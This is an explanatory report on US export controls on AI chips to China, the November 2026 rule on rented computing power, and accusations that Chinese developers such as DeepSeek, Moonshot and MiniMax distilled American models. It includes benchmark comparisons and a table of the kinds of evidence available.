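# US scrutiny of Chinese frontier AI developers: chips, model access and training practices

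## Chinese AI developers and what Washington objects to

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced computing chips to China, in part to slow the development of artificial intelligence there. Since January 2025 American officials and companies have also accused Chinese developers of training their models on answers generated by American models. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the chip rules to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and centers on six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

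*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a 2026 Just Security article that argues for sanctions, describes American motives that are both military and commercial. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, has documented dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. American laboratories spend billions of dollars on training and recover the money through subscriptions and usage fees, which cheap imitations undercut. The chip controls protect a lead in computing power. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and the Chinese share at 14%.

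### The six developers

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, counts a model as open-weight in its comparison page *开放权重模型比较* if anyone can download its weights, because users can then run the model on their own machines and adapt it. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and answers requests on its own servers. Programs send those requests through an interface called an API, and the owner usually charges by the token (a word or piece of a word). The leading American models are closed, while Chinese developers have released the weights of many of theirs.

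The same firm's Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. On 8 December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). The scores and ranks below come from this index.

DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Its R1 model, released in January 2025, rivaled OpenAI's o1 in reasoning at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion. DeepSeek's best entry in late 2026, the open-weight V4.1 Flash, scored 33 in mid-November and ranked outside the top twenty in December. It is a comparatively light model that uses 16 billion parameters for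 each token, while Moonshot's largest uses 104 billion.

Moonshot AI, an independent start-up whose investors include Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. In July 2026, its Kimi K3 scored 57 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best American model scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The successor, K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights in late October, but by mid-November it topped the list of downloadable models, and outside companies such as Databricks were serving it. In early December, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and tied with MiniMax's M4 as the top Chinese model, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

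MiniMax is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. 快科技's *一夜之间 MiniMax凭啥从斩杀线翻红？* (2026) reports that its market value had fallen about 93% from a March peak of HK$417 billion before its M4 model was released on 3 December 2026, and that the shares then rose 56% in three trading days. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists the model as proprietary, but 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported on the day of release that MiniMax planned to open the weights within weeks.

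Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing group, develops its Qwen models in-house. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its "Max" flagships with open weights. But its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November with closed weights, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Alibaba promised to release open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models. In Alibaba's own published comparison, Qwen4-Max came first on 4 of 16 tests, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Qwen4-Max ranked 15th on the index in December.

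Z.AI, also called Zhipu, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In January 2025, BIS added it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 with open weights on 2 December 2026, according to the price tracker *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed*. The model scored 42 and ranked 16th. Step 5, from StepFun, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2023 by a former Microsoft executive, ranked 17th.

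How far these companies trail depends heavily on how the gap is measured. On 9 October 2026 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in the state newspaper, put the national gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with harder tasks and more unpublished questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new. By 8 December the gap had reached 18 points, because the top American score had risen from 58 to 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) while the best Chinese score had risen by one point. Nine of the fifteen extra points therefore came from the change of tests and six from new models. 虎嗅 suggests that the new version exposed models trained to do well on public questions, but harder tasks alone could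 have the same effect. The gap also varies by task. In October K3.1 Pro beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

### How a large model is made

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly at each step so that the model predicts the next token better. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems with known solutions or writing programs that must pass a test, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. Models gain much of their ability to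 reason at length before answering in this last stage.

Chips do the arithmetic at every stage of a model's development and whenever a customer uses the finished model. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful chips, which are the first American input in dispute.

The second is model answers, which matter mostly after pretraining, when a developer needs examples of good work and not just large amounts of text. American laboratories buy many of these examples from firms that pay programmers and consultants to write and grade them. China has no comparable industry, according to Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026. One Chinese team had tried local suppliers and found the quality too poor to be worth the money. Answers from a strong American model can fill that gap, especially if they include the chain of thought,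 the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

The newsletter uses this to explain why Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026. All three are independent companies with little data of their own, whereas Alibaba can draw on data from its other businesses. The argument is plausible about who has the strongest motive, but it cannot show who did what. The newsletter acknowledges that the large groups may do the same without having been caught.

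### What distillation is

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer sends a teacher model this prompt: "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?" The teacher outputs: "From 14:10 to 16:10 is two hours, and from 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes, so the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes." The developer stores the prompt and the reply as a pair. During supervised fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's reply a more likely continuation of the prompt. One pair has almost no effect, but training on many thousands, across many kinds of problem, can teach the student to break a problem into steps as the teacher does.

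A teacher model can also grade the student model's own answers, and reinforcement learning then pushes the student toward answers that score well. Just Security reports that Anthropic alleges DeepSeek used Claude models this way. A student trained on grades doesn't have to copy the teacher's wording, which matters to anyone looking for traces of the teacher afterwards.

Distillation is a routine technique, and a company can legally use it on its own models. Fedasiuk writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that every AI laboratory uses it. American developers distill their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation can also fit a model onto a phone or specialize it for one trade. DeepSeek used it openly in January 2025, when it trained small Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and published the results.

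American officials object to distillation from another company's model in violation of its terms of use. They call it "adversarial" or "malicious" distillation; the neutral term is unauthorized distillation. It involves querying a model such as Claude or Gemini millions of times through an API to build a training set, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (April 2026).

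Analysts disagree about how much a developer gains this way. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributes part of China's rapid progress to distillation. Fedasiuk, who favors sanctions for fraud, thinks Washington overrates it, arguing that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning and that stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers but not halt them. Even Just Security concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

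### Four complaints

The American case mixes four kinds of conduct. Just Security, for example, describes smuggled chips, offshore data centers and distillation as one "persistent pattern of adaptation and circumvention". That may be a fair account of the strategy, but the four kinds differ in legal status, which has also changed over time.

Buying banned chips has involved a breach of US export rules since October 2022, but the chips covered by the ban have changed. Nvidia designed its H800 for the Chinese market to stay within the 2022 limits, and Chinese companies could lawfully buy it until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for commercial buyers in China. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips remained restricted. A senior US official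 said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, which would mean that someone broke the rules. The presence of Nvidia hardware in a Chinese data center does not by itself prove a violation, because some Nvidia chips could be bought lawfully.

Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad lawfully until 19 November 2026. The chips stay in a third country, and the Chinese customer uses them over a network or carries its training data to the site, as some did in Southeast Asia. American critics called this a loophole. BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, but the requirement does not apply retroactively to rentals that ended before that date.

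The third complaint is about access. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, but users there get around this by giving false account details or by using resellers, known as transfer stations, that pass their requests along. This breaks the providers' terms of use, which Interconnected compares to a restaurant's right to refuse service, a private right that the owner may enforce. It is less clear whether the deception also breaks a statute. Fedasiuk regards it as industrial-scale fraud and would direct sanctions at the fraud rather than the training method. Just Security sees a possible case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorized computer access, but notes that prosecutors could hardly enforce an indictment against people in China.

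American developers' terms generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so training on the answers is also a breach of contract. When the companies published their accusations in February 2026, it was unclear whether such training also broke any law. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had asked Congress to criminalize distillation that violates terms of service, which suggests that no existing law clearly did so. Prosecutors could argue that a model's outputs are trade secrets, a question that Just Security calls novel. The article also discusses the charge that American laboratories are hypocritical, since they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without asking.

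The third and fourth complaints, prohibited access and training on a model's answers, can each apply without the other. A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller to fix a bug breaks the access terms but trains nothing. A start-up in California with a valid account could use Claude's answers to train a rival model. Records of Chinese users on an American service are therefore much stronger evidence of prohibited access than of training.

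### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits to catch chips designed to stay just under them. |
| January 2025 | BIS puts Z.AI on the Entity List. DeepSeek releases R1, and White House AI adviser David Sacks says there is "substantial evidence" that it distilled OpenAI's models. |
| December 2025 | Members of Congress ask the Pentagon to designate DeepSeek a Chinese military company. |
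| January 2026 | The administration opens case-by-case review for H200 and MI325X exports to China. |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose what they call distillation campaigns against their models. |
| 23 April 2026 | A White House memo accuses mainly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation. |
| 21 July 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions on Chinese laboratories that built models on "theft". |
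| 22 July 2026 | White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. |
| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies takes effect. |

### Who holds the evidence

Sellers, shippers, data center operators and customs services each hold some of the evidence about chips, and parts of it become public through court cases, company filings and BIS notices. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the records of which accounts queried their models and how often, and outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish. US agencies add their own intelligence but usually share only the conclusions.

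Independent researchers can train a student model on a teacher model's answers and measure how much it improves. This shows what distillation can do, but not what any Chinese company did. They can also download open-weight models and look for traces of a teacher, which becomes harder when a developer stops releasing the weights of its flagship model, as Alibaba did in November 2026. Anyone can compare public test scores and release dates with the dates of the American measures. The training data would be the most direct evidence on the fourth complaint, but the Chinese developers hold it.

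## US rules on advanced chips and rented computing power

The American chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually requires sellers to apply for a license rather than banning sales outright, and it announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use.

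### How the controls work

BIS gives each controlled product a number. Advanced computing chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. Some products that contain such chips fall under other numbers, for instance because they encrypt data. BIS adds the suffix ".z" to those numbers and controls the products in much the same way.

BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models since 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The strictest category, 3A090.a, begins at 4,800 TPP. A buyer could get around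 that limit by combining many small chips, so BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Category 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker data center chips, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

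BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and Macau, which BIS lists separately, faces the same chip rules. BIS publishes a licensing policy for each combination of product and destination. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant can expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. BIS keeps individual applications confidential, so outsiders usually learn of a decision only if the company discloses it or someone leaks it.

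Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. US export controls cover foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rules, which apply when a manufacturer relies on certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. BIS has widened these rules several times. In December 2024 it extended them to more foreign-made goods and added new controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. In January 2025 it extended the rule for advanced computing products to shipments anywhere in the world.

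The license requirement applies to Chinese companies even when they take delivery abroad. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this on 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), after BIS stopped enforcing a later rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, companies had become unsure whether the requirement still applied.

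### From the first limits to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first controls, of 7 October 2022, restricted both chips and the equipment to make them. They covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of its best chips but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and introduced TPP and performance density in their present form. It also added measures against circumvention, including license requirements for many countries outside D:5 through which chips might reach China (Thompson Hine, 2023).

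The Biden administration went much further in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with 18 close allies largely exempt. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also created the first export control on AI model weights, numbered 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but not open-weight models.

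Chipmakers and several allied governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Parts of it repeated or reinforced older requirements, and companies could not tell which of those still applied.

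### Which chips American companies may sell to China

While the worldwide rule was dormant, the US government reversed its policy on direct sales to China more than once. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its TPP of about 2,400 is about 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster, so it is well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China required a license. In July it agreed to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share.

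BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. A chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 and H100 each have a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of 36,000 and does not qualify. The applicant must also meet several conditions, such as independent testing of the chips in the United States and a limit on the volume shipped to China relative to American sales.

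The rule eased restrictions only on exports from the United States to China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that wanted chips delivered anywhere else. A Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of obtaining H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for its own data center in Singapore. It could rent computing power to use more powerful chips or to avoid the license process.

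### Why renting fell outside the rules

Export law concerns the movement of things such as chips, software and technical drawings. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these. It sends a program and data to a machine that stays where it is and gets back the results. In January 2009 BIS wrote in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity this way was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley, concludes that until November 2026 American export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to customers in countries where the hardware itself could not be sent without a license.

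The 2023 headquarters test did not close this gap, because it applied to the company that received the chips. If a Chinese developer rented time on chips bought by a Malaysian company, the test applied to the Malaysian company.

Some members of Congress concluded that BIS needed a clearer mandate. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to let the agency regulate remote access as it regulates shipments. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Meanwhile, the administration worked on a rule under its existing powers. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the draft a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

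### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule in mid-November and put it into force on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule's own text, adds a section numbered 744.24 to the regulations. (Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" there in place of "artificial intelligence".)

The new section controls the purpose for which someone ships or transfers a chip, without declaring renting to be an export. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies access to a large volume of computing power. Wiley therefore finds that the 2009 position still holds in principle but covers much less than before. The Remote Access Security Act would have let BIS regulate the rental itself.

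As an example of how the test works, suppose an operator in Japan orders 1,000 B200 chips and plans to rent 400 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Beijing.

1. The chips must be covered items. The B200 falls under 3A090, so it qualifies. The section also covers 4A090 computers, ".z" products and related software and technology, but leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
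2. The customer must have its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The subsidiary is in Singapore but its parent is in Beijing, so it counts.
3. The customer's access must exceed 12,000,000 TPP. The 400 chips come to 14,400,000.
4. The exporter must have "knowledge" of the planned use. In American export law, this includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out.

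The shipment therefore needs a license, and BIS will review the application case by case. By its text, the control applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer has its headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as a control on data centers in embargoed countries.

If the operator first rents the chips to Japanese companies and takes on the Beijing company's subsidiary as a customer a year later, it needs a license at that point. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, even if that company had no part in the original sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Installing the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't remove the license requirement. Export rules often exempt foreign products with a small share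 of American content, but BIS doesn't allow that exemption here.

One exempt use is running recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see on shopping sites and social media. BIS does not consider these systems a comparable threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because Chinese internet groups rent large amounts of computing power abroad to run them. But the same chips can train a language model, and an operator may find it hard to tell what a customer is running.

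BIS defends the whole section as "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a license to receive the chips, but it could rent the same computing power without one. BIS says this power could support the development of weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The argument is strong on capability, since a model trained in Johor is no weaker than one trained in Shanghai. It is less convincing as a description of the law, because BIS had treated remote computing as outside its regulations for seventeen years.

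### The threshold in numbers

Morrison Foerster and Wiley both put the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Dividing that total by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips needed to reach it. The figures below are rounded and use the manufacturers' published speeds. The last column applies the January 2026 limits on TPP and memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at 12,000,000 TPP | Direct sale to China |
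|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | Case-by-case review possible |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 | Case-by-case review possible |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300, as used in GB300 racks | 60,000 | 200 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia sells the B300 in cabinets of 72 connected chips. Two such cabinets stay below the threshold and three exceed it.

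DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 chips in 2.79 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Each H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so the cluster totaled about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the new threshold. With 760 H800s, which is roughly the threshold, the same training would have taken about five months. Later models need more computing power. Moonshot's largest model uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion in V3, so training it on the same amount of text would take more than a year at the threshold.

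A single rental just under the 12,000,000 TPP threshold is too small to pretrain a leading model in a competitive time, but large enough for experiments, fine-tuning and serving many customers. A developer might try to rent just under that amount from each of ten operators. BIS partly anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities that operate over a network as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. Ten unrelated operators might not meet that description. Pretraining across them would be slow because the chips must exchange data constantly, but a developer could fairly easily divide up separate experiments or the generation of training data.

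The definition also causes problems for honest operators, because nearly all large cloud companies connect their data centers. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites as one, and suggests they consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm regards the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for public comment.

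It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to supplying "an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country, and in another to supplying "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s at one site. Each uses about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they use 15.8 million. The operator would need a license only if their use is added together.

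### Services that already existed

Data centers that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that fail to do so "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because an operator that imported its chips in 2025 and keeps renting them to the same customer isn't shipping or transferring anything, so BIS can mainly withhold its next shipment. That is still a serious threat to a growing operator, which needs new chips every year or two to stay competitive.

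Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data center projects with Chinese customers. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could face penalties if their projects already needed a license.

Whether Chinese developers could legally train models on rented chips before November 2026 may depend largely on the difference between exporting chips *to* a company and exporting them *for* it. The BIS guidance of May 2026 refers to exports *to* companies headquartered in China, but in the November rule BIS writes that sellers already needed a license to export chips *for* such companies. If a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 chips in 2024 solely to fulfill a contract with a Chinese developer, one could argue that the export was for the developer, even though the Malaysian company owned the chips throughout. An operator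 that bought chips for its general business and later found a Chinese customer has a much better defense. Training on rented chips before November 2026 was therefore not necessarily illegal, but some of the rental contracts may have been open to challenge.

### Who wrote the rule, and how

The Treasury Department and the president's National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it, according to BIS (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS employs the engineers and licensing officers who know how operators work and will have to apply the rule. They might have settled the unclear points about linked sites and multiple customers, although BIS's own earlier chip rules also needed corrections and clarifications.

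The government issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure, the interim final rule, for emergencies. BIS, however, normally uses it for chip controls, as it did in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, partly because a long consultation would give buyers time to stock up. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the text, but the rule applies in the meantime.

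### Five more countries, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning someone there might secretly pass the chips on to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security staff.

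Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Supporters can argue that American companies are easier to supervise and punish. The exemption also gives these companies a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing data center markets.

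BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower standing in the export control system.

In the same document, BIS formally deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control on model weights. This changed little, since the government had never enforced the control. The control would not have stopped distillation anyway, because distillation requires only a model's answers. Morrison Foerster points out that an exception for companies that make chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing both survive from the old framework. Without that reach, a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia might have fallen outside American jurisdiction, and the new license requirements would have had much less effect.

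The rule also tightens a control on chip factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and its later amendments require a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless a trusted designer or other evidence shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have an AI chip it designed made abroad by describing it as a chip outside 3A090.a.

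### Costs in Southeast Asia

Malaysia is the most visibly exposed country. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved data center and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit, 35.2% of all approved investment, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Johor state, across the strait from Singapore, has become the country's main data center hub, and some projects there depend on Chinese tenants.

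Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. Projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers, or cannot show how they will comply, may struggle to find funding. One unnamed source, a Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project, was more pessimistic and said that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But the same person said that, before the rule, some operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, half of it for Chinese clients, because a cheap long-term price was worth more than the penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might therefore never have been built even without the rule.

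Other industry sources expect less damage, since Malaysian data centers also serve social media and online retail, which the recommender exemption may protect. American companies, the largest foreign investors in Malaysia over the same period, keep their access to chips. The damage falls mainly on local and Chinese-linked operators that built data centers for AI training.

American officials would answer that these operators profited from a gap in the controls, and that the risk of diversion is real. On 24 November BIS added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips. Malaysia's trade ministry told data centers not to serve them and said the country would not be a channel for evading export controls. But an operator with a Chinese tenant now needs a license too, even if it has complete records and has diverted nothing. For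 that operator the case-by-case policy matters more than the threshold, and in early December it was still unknown how strictly BIS would apply that policy.

### The defense bill

A later administration can withdraw a BIS rule as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress can make controls harder to reverse, and often does so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill it almost always passes. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

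That text includes three bills on chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would treat exports of advanced chips to China somewhat like arms sales, giving congressional committees 30 days to review and block a license. This would directly affect the H200 policy of January 2026. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips and require exporters to report signs of diversion. This would help BIS find chips that have moved to China, but location checks would not reveal rentals to Chinese customers, because rented chips stay where their owners declared them. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

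The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three. If Congress leaves it out, the control on renting will still depend on BIS's existing powers. A company that challenges section 744.24 could then point out that the House thought a new law was necessary. The government could reply that it controls what happens to exported chips, as it has long done with other goods, and does not regulate the rental service itself.

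Opponents of the additions object both to their content and to putting them in the defense bill. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues in the opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that lawmakers should keep the bill free of measures that would harm the American AI chip industry. The usual commercial argument is that lost sales reduce the money available for research and push Chinese buyers toward Chinese-made chips. Supporters of controls reply that China is building its own chip industry anyway and that demand elsewhere is strong enough to absorb the supply.

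A proposed US defence bill contained three laws on chip exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary. It reported on 9 December that the bill would go to the House Rules Committee that day and then to both chambers for a final vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

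## Company records, inspections and blacklistings: where Chinese developers get chips

Nobody publishes a count of the American chips that Chinese developers use, so outsiders have to rely on records made for other purposes. The manufacturer, owner, landlord and user of a server in Malaysia may be four different companies, and most records cover only one or two of them. The distinction also matters legally, because until November 2026 the export rules depended mainly on who received a chip and much less on who used it.

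| Record | Who produces it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | The developer | Which chips a training run used, by the developer's own account | Leaves out earlier experiments, purchase dates and locations |
| Corporate filings | Companies, for public registries | Owners, addresses, loans and pledged assets | Seldom identifies who uses the equipment |
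| Customs data | Exporters and importers | Declared value and destination of servers | Smugglers declare false contents or destinations |
| Site inspections | BIS, local authorities, chip sellers | Which machines were present on one day | Can miss remote users and later removals |
| Court cases | Prosecutors and defendants | Particular shipments, often with prices and dates | Covers only people who were caught |
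| Entity List notices | BIS and other US agencies | That officials saw grounds to restrict a company | Need not rest on a past violation |

### What developers disclose

DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 H800 chips for its V3 model covers only the final training run, not earlier research or trial runs. The company put the cost of that run at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In September 2025, in material accompanying a *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek said it had trained R1 on 512 H800s and used A100s for preparatory work. The October 2022 rules covered the A100, an older Nvidia chip, but DeepSeek's parent fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before then, so owning them does not indicate a violation.

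Other developers have said less about their chips. MiniMax reported in 2025 that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $535,000 in rental fees. Moonshot said it trained Kimi K2 on H800s but did not say how many.

All three companies therefore named a chip that they could lawfully buy until October 2023. They did not document when they or their suppliers bought the chips, and a developer that also used smuggled chips would have a reason to omit them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H100s, which sellers could not export to China without a license. This estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's own figure of 2,048 chips, which covers only one training run. But SemiAnalysis did not publish the records behind its estimate, so readers cannot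 check it.

### Megaspeed's orders

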